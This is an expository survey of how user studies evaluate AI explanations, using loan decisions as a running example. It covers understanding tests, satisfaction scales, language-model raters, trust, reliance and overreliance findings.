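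It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, which an amendment in July 2026 left unchanged, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the main rules for credit-scoring systems to 2 December 2027. It does not postpone Article 86, so on a literal reading that article already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so a lender could argue that Article 86 does not cover any system yet. Until a court decides the point, an applicant refused a loan by a fully automated system has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

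## How user studies measure understanding and satisfaction

Only a test with people can show whether loan applicants understand a lender's explanation, even if a court has required it to be intelligible. Researchers may ask participants to predict the model's output, make a decision with the model's help, or rate the explanation. The same explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

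### Real tasks, simplified tasks and tests without people

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

| Level | Who takes part | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users, on the real task | Loan officers decide on real applications, with or without explanations. |
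| Human-grounded | Lay people, on a simplified task | Online volunteers predict what the lender will decide about invented applicants. |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the conditions in each rule. |

Application-grounded tests give the most relevant evidence but are the hardest to carry out. The lender would have to wait years to learn which borrowers repaid, and would never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) says the key reason for using simplified tasks is that the intended users are hard to find. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), tests without people are most useful when a method is still in development or when a human study would raise ethical concerns. They are also the most common. Rong and colleagues cite a review in which only about a fifth of XAI evaluations involved people.

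The levels combine who takes part with what they do, and these can vary separately. Application-grounded tests can involve lay people, although many summaries equate these tests with experts. A loan refusal letter, for example, is meant for a lay reader, so a study of ordinary applicants trying to qualify for a real loan would also belong at that level.

### Study designs and sample sizes

In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one version of the system, such as the loan decision with or without a chart. In a within-subjects design, everyone sees all the versions in turn. A mixed design combines the two. For example, one study divided people into three groups by their knowledge of machine learning and showed every group the same four scenarios. Of the 97 user studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, slightly over 55 per cent were between-subjects, around 30 per cent within-subjects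 and about 15 per cent mixed.

A within-subjects study needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves. The usual approximations for the number of participants are:

between-subjects: n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

within-subjects: n in total = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

- d is the difference between two versions, in standard deviations.
- r is the correlation between a person's scores on the two versions.
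- 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold of 0.05.
- 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

A between-subjects study needs about 63 people per group, or 126 in all, to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. A within-subjects study needs about 32 in all if the correlation between each person's scores in the two conditions is 0.5. However, people in a within-subjects study carry over what they have learned. Someone who has just studied the weights in a loan formula will predict a lender's decisions better afterwards, whichever explanation comes next. Researchers therefore vary the order of the explanations, which balances the carry-over between them but doesn't remove it.

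Between-subjects studies usually have at least 30 participants, and the largest in the review had 1,250 people in five groups. Within-subjects studies of lay people had up to 740. Experts are much harder to recruit. One study in the review had 14 medical professionals and another had five radiologists, and Rong and colleagues cite an analysis of 73 sources on expertise in which most studies had only five to ten experts. By the formula above, a study of five radiologists could reliably detect only differences of at least 1.25 standard deviations, and the formula underestimates this threshold for such a small group. A study of that size can show how experts use an explanation, but a finding of "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that no difference exists.

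### Tests of understanding

Measured understanding is how well people do on questions with correct answers about the model. The table lists the main tests that Rong and colleagues describe, each written as a question about the loan model.

| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the lender approve someone with an income of 55, a debt ratio of 30, four years in the job and no missed payments? | Yes (the score is 0.35) |
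| Relative simulation | Two people have spent two years in their jobs and missed no payments. Who scores higher, the one with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 20, or the one with 60 and 40? | The one with 50 and 20 (0.5 against −0.2) |
| Counterfactual simulation | What debt ratio would get the refused applicant a loan? | About 13 or less |
| Feature query | Does the formula use housing? | No |
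| Marginal effect query | Does another year in the job raise or lower the score? | It raises it |
| Failure prediction | The lender approves someone with an income of 90 who is about to lose their job. Is this likely to be a mistake? | Yes, because the formula can't take the job loss into account |

Forward simulation is one of the most common tests, but its scores are hard to interpret on their own. If the lender refuses 14 of the 20 applicants in a test, someone who always answers "refused" will score 70 per cent. People can also guess that high earners with few debts get loans without having seen the formula. Only a comparison with a group that saw no explanation can separate this common sense from what people learned from the explanation. Scores also depend on whether people can still see the explanation during the test, because they may be able to read the answer from it, for example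 by adding up the bars of an attribution chart.

The result can depend on the choice of test. Rong and colleagues describe a study by Siddhant Arora and colleagues in which counterfactual simulation detected differences between explanations that forward simulation did not. They also report Zachary Lipton's point that simulation is a reasonable measure only for models simple enough for a person to follow. Nobody can calculate how a large neural network will classify a photograph, so feature queries may be fairer for such models. Counterfactual simulation is closest to the refused applicant's real problem of how to qualify. A developer looking for faults would learn more from failure prediction.

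### Felt understanding, satisfaction and workload

Felt understanding is how well people think they understand the model. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Satisfaction is how content people are with an explanation or the whole system, and workload is how much effort the task seems to take. The table lists some common measures.

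| What it measures | Measure | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with an explanation | Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Rate eight statements from 1 to 5 |
| Workload | NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance |
| Ease of use | System Usability Scale | Rate ten statements about the system |

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which recommended measuring satisfaction separately from the quality of the explanation, the joint performance of person and system, and users' understanding, curiosity, trust and reliance. The scale still partly mixes satisfaction with users' feeling that they understand the system. One of its statements, as quoted in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), is "Through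 the explanation, I know how the machine learner works". Others say that the explanation is satisfying and that it seems complete. Users usually can't judge completeness, since an explanation doesn't list what it leaves out.

Satisfaction with an explanation can also differ from satisfaction with the system. An applicant who is refused a loan may find the lender's letter clear and still dislike the lender. Mangold and colleagues code the two separately for this reason, and warn that user studies often do not evaluate a system's explanatory parts at all.

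Researchers need to pair workload with a second measure, because people who ignore an explanation may find the task easy. Some researchers measure effort through behaviour instead of ratings. For example, Ashraf Abdul and colleagues recorded how long people took to read and memorise an explanation, in a study included in Rong and colleagues' review.

Michael Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding lower after a test that required them to apply it. Psychologists call such initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. A questionnaire given before such a test will therefore show higher self-rated understanding than the same questionnaire given afterwards. By contrast, in a study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, showing people a model's inner workings improved their measured understanding but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood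 it.

### What validation involves

A validated questionnaire is a set of questions shown by separate testing to measure what it claims to measure. Researchers first check that the questions cover the right subject, often by asking experts whether each one is essential. The content validity ratio summarises the experts' answers:

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who call the question essential. The ratio is 0.7 if 17 out of 20 experts do, and 0 if only half do. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) report in *Beyond Satisfaction* that Hoffman and colleagues used this method on nine questions about satisfaction.

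Users may read the questions differently from experts, so agreement among experts isn't enough. Researchers also check whether answers to related questions rise and fall together, whether people give similar answers on another day, and whether total scores relate to other measures as expected. On a satisfaction scale, for example, people who choose to keep using an explanation should score higher than people who switch it off. Translating a scale or dropping a question can change these properties, so researchers may need to test it again.

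Most questionnaires in XAI studies haven't been validated. Of the 28 trust questionnaires that Mangold and colleagues found, only four were at least partly validated, meaning that some or all of their questions came from a validated scale. Of 18 questionnaires on understandability, five were validated. Many researchers write their own questions or use a single statement, so two studies that report higher "understanding" may have measured different things. For understandability, Mangold and colleagues suggest a subscale from a questionnaire that Madsen developed to measure trust between people and computers.

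Even a perfectly validated satisfaction scale would measure only satisfaction, and three sets of experiments show that satisfaction can reveal little about what people are able to do.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York City with help from a model that was a weighted sum, like the loan formula. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw the weights or did not. All four versions gave the same predictions for nearly every flat, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

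Participants first saw ten flats with their actual prices. For each of 12 new flats, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. This procedure yields three measures:

simulation error = |m − uₘ|

deviation = |m − uₐ|

prediction error = |a − uₐ|

Here m is the model's prediction, uₘ is the person's guess at that prediction, uₐ is the person's own estimate of the price and a is the actual price. Suppose the model predicts $1.0 million for a flat that sold for $1.2 million. Someone who guesses that the model will predict $0.8 million and then estimates the price at $0.9 million has a simulation error of $0.2 million, a deviation of $0.1 million and a prediction error of $0.3 million.

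In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output with the least error (simulation error, p < 0.001). Yet their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants on ordinary flats. People who saw all eight weights had the highest simulation error of the four groups, higher even than people who saw no weights.

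The last two flats tested whether people could catch a mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), but the flat had no actual price to compare their estimates with. For a real flat with two bathrooms and one bedroom, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model's prediction, though people who saw the weights estimated the price less accurately. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave much the same results, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but it used the same two unusual flats.

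The later experiments suggest why this happened. When people estimated all the prices before they knew about the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the weights had probably overloaded people, who then failed to notice the unusual number of bathrooms. In the same way, a loan officer who can calculate any applicant's score, and would therefore get full marks on a forward simulation test with ordinary cases, might not notice that a clerk has typed 3 years in the job instead of 23.

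### Preferences that reverse with the task

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results from a simplified task carry over to decision-making. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each meal. Everyone who received explanations saw two types. One showed four similar meals, from which people had to infer the answer. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which people could combine with what they knew about those foods.

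In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer while seeing a meal's true fat content. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

| Measure | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted more | Examples (58 per cent of people) | Ingredients (65 per cent) |
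| Preferred | Examples (62 per cent) | Ingredients (63 per cent) |
| Correct answers overall | 64 per cent with either type | No significant difference |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40 per cent with examples, 41 with ingredients | 63 per cent with examples, 48 with ingredients |

This is the reversal between examples and rules mentioned earlier, where the ingredient lists count as rules. The prediction task would therefore have misled a designer about which type people would like in use. People preferred the ingredient lists in the decision task, but a designer who followed that preference would have chosen the type that left them less able to reject the AI's mistakes (p = 0.01).

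Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but can ignore them when making a decision. Their interviews give this some support. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which also makes people pay attention, and eight preferred examples, as people had in the prediction task. But most of the participants were graduate students, and many of the eleven accepted the AI's mistakes more often when they saw examples, the opposite of the online result.

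The evidence against prediction tasks is weaker than the evidence against preferences. The two experiments differed in their participants, the AI's explanations and the information on the screen. Neither task showed a significant difference in overall accuracy, so their results differed only in the cases where the AI erred. The gap between preference and performance, by contrast, appeared within one group of people doing one task. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and obtained the same main results.

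A study can ask people to decide for themselves and still give them a simplified task. Judging photographs of food online, for example, is very different from really deciding what to eat, partly because it has no consequences for anyone's health.

### Explanations that only sound informative

Shymanski and colleagues tested whether people rate a useful explanation differently from an empty, or "placebic", one. Their 189 participants chose the age at which each imaginary American should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over a lifetime.

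Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages to file after each choice. One group of 63 saw nothing more. A second group also read placebic text, which said, for example, that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The third read "actionable" text, which gave a reason they could use again, such as that people with a long lifespan should file later to increase their monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new scenarios without explanations.

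| Measure | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People who had read actionable explanations made smaller errors in the test than those who had read placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Their errors were also smaller than those of people who had no explanations, but not significantly (p = 0.073). They did earn significantly larger bonuses than people without explanations (p = 0.036), and the bonuses depended on accuracy.

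The two groups that read explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI. Shymanski and colleagues showed this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. Finding no significant difference would not have been enough, because a small study can easily miss a real one. With a limit of half a point on a seven-point scale, the equivalence result was just significant (p = 0.048). For ratings of the practice session and of how much the explanations had helped, the data showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

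The satisfaction result only partly reflects what people thought of the explanations, because it averages three statements and only one mentions them. The other two are about enjoying the AI and enjoying working with it. People could easily have enjoyed these equally with both texts, even if they noticed that one text was less informative. A questionnaire focused on the explanation might have shown a difference, since people's ratings did distinguish meaningful explanations from meaningless ones in the study by Nourani and colleagues.

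People filled in the survey after the test had shown them their errors and bonuses. Those who had done better were more satisfied with the practice session (r = −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and thought the explanations had helped more (r = −0.32), so these ratings may partly reflect how pleased people were with their results. Researchers who want to know what people think of an explanation should ask before revealing the scores.

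### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers ask language models to rate explanations instead. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from 14 models with ratings from 216 people. One of the models, gpt-oss 120b, had written 18 versions of the explanation for each of 989 film recommendations, with different information about the viewer and the recommender system. The models rated all the explanations, and the people rated a sample from five of the versions. Each rater scored six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation", from 1 to 5.

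Larger models generally came closer to people's ratings. Grok 4.1 Fast came closest, with an agreement of 0.446 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Its rank correlation with people, which compares only the order of the ratings, was 0.409. People barely agreed with each other, with values between 0.04 and 0.11 in the five groups, so no single judge could have matched them all. The models varied less than people did, so a designer who relied on the models would underestimate how much users differ.

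The models also had the same weaknesses as people. Both gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer and harder to read, and both ranked last a single sentence based on the path the recommender had actually followed to the film. People's favourite came from a prompt that contained nothing about the viewer's history or the recommender's reasoning, so the model writing the explanation had to make up the viewer's tastes. Invented tastes were harder to spot because people and models were judging recommendations meant for somebody else, but a judge that can't tell a true explanation from an invented one is still of little use for checking faithfulness.

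*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reported closer agreement between GPT-5.4's ratings and people's. In the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, GPT-5.4 rated the output of SHAP, LIME and three other methods on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how far an explanation helps someone take the right next step). Forty-eight people then rated some of the same explanations. Across 32 pairs of average ratings, the correlation between GPT-5.4 and people was 0.693.

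Those 32 pairs came from only four explanations, each rated on eight qualities. A high correlation could arise because people and GPT-5.4 both rate explanations higher for clarity than for transparency, even if their ratings favour different explanations. A designer choosing between explanations needs the ratings to agree on which explanation is best. For actionability, GPT-5.4 ranked the four explanations in nearly the opposite order to people (a correlation of −0.894), and for simplicity it ranked them in the same order. Two rankings of four items match perfectly by chance once in 24 times, so neither result is reliable. The study also averaged GPT-5.4's ratings across its four roles before comparing them with people's, so it didn't test whether the ratings GPT-5.4 gave as a "manager" resemble a real manager's.

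GPT-5.4's ratings of faithfulness are the most doubtful. It was told which method had produced each explanation and what type of model the explanation described, so its ratings could reflect their reputations. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.127) between these ratings and a technical test that removes features in order of their stated importance and records how much the model's output changes. The ratings did correlate strongly with measures of stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but a stable explanation can still be consistently wrong.

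A language model that reproduced people's ratings exactly would also reproduce the problems found in the experiments with people. It would probably have given higher ratings to the ingredient lists that made the AI's mistakes harder to catch. Testing language models' understanding instead wouldn't solve this, because a model can easily multiply the loan formula's weights, so we would learn little from its results about whether an applicant could.

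Both teams recommend using language models to narrow down a large number of explanations before testing them with people, which is a sensible way to save money. But designers should first check that the explanations are faithful to the system. In the film study, a shortlist based on the models' ratings would have dropped the only one of the five versions that described what the recommender had done.

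## Trust, reliance and joint performance

People who work with an AI have to decide whether to accept each of its answers. Designers hope that explanations will help users accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, but in many experiments explanations have made people accept more answers of both kinds.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Trust is what a person feels or believes about a system, and reliance is what they do with its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but take the advice because they have no better option, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

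Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. A long-established scale by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues has 12 statements about a system, several of which express distrust, and people rate each from 1 to 7. Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale for explainable AI has eight statements, rated from 1 to 5. Some studies use a single statement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which reports an experiment on healthier meals, used "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement". A high score on any of these scales is desirable only if the system is trustworthy, which the scales don't measure.

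Trust scores are also poor predictors of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation (r = 0.425). In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) found that two groups had the same median trust score, 3.38, although one accepted significantly more wrong advice. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it when it picked the wrong ingredient to replace, but not significantly more likely to do so when it picked the right one.

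### What a rise in agreement can hide

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. Researchers usually report overreliance as a percentage of the cases in which the AI is wrong, and underreliance as a percentage of the cases in which it is right. A person and an AI achieve complementary performance if they do better together than either would alone.

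Suppose a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right on 80 of them. The officer first sees only the AI's advice, and then sees explanations as well.

| Measure | Advice alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Agreement with the AI (per cent) | 80 | 91 |
| Underreliance (per cent) | 12.5 | 5 |
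| Overreliance (per cent) | 50 | 75 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 81 |

Accuracy has risen by just one point, because the officer accepts six more right answers but also five more wrong ones. A lender that measured only agreement would still think the explanations a great success. As in the earlier loan officer example, the result depends on the AI's accuracy. At these rates of acceptance, explanations do more good than harm only if the AI is right more than about 77 per cent of the time.

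All of these measures need a known right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined how people choose among AI advisers on personal and moral questions, which may have no single correct answer.

### Why researchers ask for a first answer

With advice alone, the officer accepts half of the AI's mistakes. This doesn't show that the AI misled anyone, because the officer might have made the same mistakes without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer before they see the advice and then let them change their minds. They leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can tell from those whose judgement the person followed. Two measures remain:

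relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / wrong first answers when the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / right first answers when the AI was wrong

Suppose the loan officer would get 70 of the 100 decisions right alone, divided as in the next table.

| First answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Correct in the end, advice alone | Correct in the end, with explanations |
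|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 | 81 |

Explanations raise relative AI reliance from 50 to 80 per cent and lower relative self-reliance from 100 to 50 per cent. With advice alone, the officer accepts ten wrong answers, but would have made all ten mistakes anyway. With explanations, the officer also abandons five right answers for the AI's wrong ones. The overreliance figures of 50 and 75 per cent count both kinds of error together.

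In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion, before seeing any explanations. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of their 203 right first answers, which gives a relative self-reliance of 54 per cent. When it was right, they corrected only 200 of their 481 wrong first answers, a relative AI reliance of 42 per cent.

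Both measures have become common. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used relative AI reliance and 20 asked for a first answer in at least one experiment. But asking people to answer first is also a way of making them think harder, and it may reduce the overreliance that researchers are trying to measure. A loan officer who sees the score as soon as they open the file may accept more of the AI's mistakes than these experiments suggest. The relative measures are also calculated from few cases. In Johnson's study, the AI was wrong on 12 of 40 images, and only those of the 12 that a participant had first judged correctly counted towards that person's self-reliance.

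### The average effect

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies statistically. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started with 393 articles and found nine that reported comparable accuracy figures for people with and without help. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, so if one standard deviation was ten percentage points, an effect of 0.07 would be less than one point and an effect of 0.59 about six.

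| Comparison | Results pooled | People | Average effect | 95 per cent confidence interval | Range to expect in other studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations against AI advice alone | 11 | 999 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | −0.59 to 0.74 |
| Explanations against no AI | 33 | 5,083 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | −0.54 to 1.71 |

People did clearly better with an AI that explained itself than with no AI, but nearly all of this gain seems to come from the AI's advice, since the average effect of adding explanations was close to zero. Explanations may still matter in some cases, because the range in the last column includes both sizeable gains and sizeable losses. The analysis also counted confidence scores as explanations in some of the studies, so it is an imprecise test of explanations in the narrower sense.

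In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with an AI against either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse (an effect size of −0.23). It tended to do better than both when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Researchers are still trying to reconcile studies that report improvements in task performance with those that find negligible or even negative effects. Haag (2026) conducted another meta-analysis for this reason, with 4,589 participants, in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*.

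One reason for the small averages is that explanations often change how willing people are to accept advice without making them better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in words increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke the recommendation down. But the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515).

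Explanations can also make people rely less on an AI. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images, and explanations shown with confidence scores made them better at keeping their own right answers but worse at adopting the AI's right answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposed giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. This could reduce underreliance without encouraging people who already accept too much of the AI's advice, but the system would need to track its user's trust from moment to moment.

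### When the AI is too good to improve on

If an AI is much better than its user at a task, the user's best strategy is to accept everything it says, and an explanation can only interfere with that. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that most studies reporting benefits from explanations had used an AI of this kind. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy alone and 75 per cent with an AI that gave explanations. The explanations seemed to help because they brought people's answers closer to the AI's, but the AI alone was more accurate still, at 87 per cent.

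Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). About 100 people completed each version of each task. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. Bonuses for high scores rewarded people who outperformed the AI. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlights of the most influential words in a review or an argument for an answer to a logic question.

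People and the AI achieved complementary performance on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve it. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of the AI's choice. The difference between the last two scores was not significant (p = 0.24). On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

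An overly strong AI can therefore account for why people with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, but not for why explanations failed to help here, where there was plenty of room for improvement. The confidence scores are a more likely reason, because they already showed people which answers were doubtful. Explanations might have helped more if people had seen only the AI's recommendations.

How much people's mistakes overlap with the AI's may matter more for joint accuracy than how accurate each is on average. On book reviews, people could easily spot most of the AI's errors, and explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Participants were shown the right answer after each review, so they may have come to ignore an AI that made obvious mistakes. If people and an AI find the same cases difficult, they have much less to gain from working together, even when their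 average accuracy is similar.

### Explanations that people don't think about

Buçinca and colleagues attributed overreliance on AI to people not thinking enough about its explanations. Checking every explanation takes effort, so people may instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and rely on that impression, treating the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. The researchers tested three ways to make people think, which they called cognitive forcing functions. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only on request.

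The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. The table gives percentages for the participants' choice of the highest-carbohydrate ingredient.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Made to think |
|---|---|---|---|
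| Right ingredient, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64 | 48 |

Making people think more reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 per cent (p = 0.003) but didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, these people did slightly worse when the AI was right, picking the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time instead of 72. When the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people who had no AI. The people who liked and trusted the system most also tended to do worst when it was wrong.

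On the complete task, which included the replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort caught significantly more of the AI's mistakes when made to think. Their success rate rose from 2 to 11 per cent, and the others' from 3 to 6 per cent. The experiment shows that thinking first makes people more independent. It does not show that thinking first makes them use explanations better, because every group that had the AI's help could see explanations, and people might have resisted suggestions without explanations just as well.

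Two newer studies suggest that extra effort is not enough to improve people's decisions. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. An AI based on GPT-4 was right 80 per cent of the time. Tutors spent 5.9 seconds on each judgement with the AI's answer alone and 10.3 seconds when it came with written reasons, and the other participants slowed down by a similar amount. Neither written reasons nor highlighted words significantly improved accuracy, and the written reasons increased overreliance (p = 0.004).

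In Johnson's study of effort without explanations, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group believed that the disease was life-threatening and that they could earn a bonus of £4.50. The other group believed that it was mild and that the bonus was £1.50. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis with the AI's help, but accepted more of its mistakes. Johnson suggests that people under pressure deferred to the AI because they had trouble confirming their own judgement.

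### Answers that people can check

Checking an explanation may also take as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and that the explanations in earlier experiments had saved little effort. They tested this in five studies, in which a total of 731 people had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation showed the route to that exit, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong.

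In the first study, 340 people solved mazes with or without the route highlighted. The highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily without it. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and, in an unplanned analysis, also improved accuracy.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, left, up, right" describe the same route but are tedious to follow, and people who saw them accepted as many mistakes as people with no explanation. In another version, the highlighting turned blue after the route had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but the group was very small. In a further study of 114 people, participants overrelied less when the bonus for each right answer was 50 cents rather than one cent. This is the opposite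 of what Johnson found, perhaps because anyone who tries hard enough can solve a maze, whereas effort may not be enough to make a difficult diagnosis.

These are the clearest demonstrations that an explanation can reduce overreliance, but mazes are unusually favourable because the explanation lets users check the answer. An unbroken route proves that the exit is right, and a route through a wall proves that the AI made a mistake. Few explanations in XAI allow this kind of check. An attribution chart shows which features moved an applicant's score, but a loan officer who agrees with every bar still doesn't know whether the applicant will repay. The officer can check the data, though, and could find the clerk's typing error that way.

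Other evidence favours explanations that people can check. In the experiment described earlier, links to sources helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers, while its fluent justifications made people more likely to accept them. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer.

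In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 participants solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They got 37.0 per cent right alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Only the explanation made them more confident. A second study, with 100 people and harder puzzles, also found no significant benefit from adding explanations or probabilities to the AI's answer.

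The third study used LSAT questions, four groups of 20 people and an AI that answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly. The last column shows how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong.

| What people saw | Correct overall | Agreed when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| With probabilities | 47.0 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
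| With an expert's explanation | 55.5 | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5 | 89.2 | 47.5 |

People who read the language model's explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which appropriate reliance requires and most studies do not find. Their accuracy of 72.5 per cent was also higher than the AI's 60 per cent. Readers can compare each step of a verbal argument with the wording of the question, so the result is consistent with the idea that explanations help when people can check them. It is less obvious why the experts' explanations, which readers could check in the same way, helped so much less. These explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, in which researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, and it is hard to spot the flaw in a good argument for a wrong answer.

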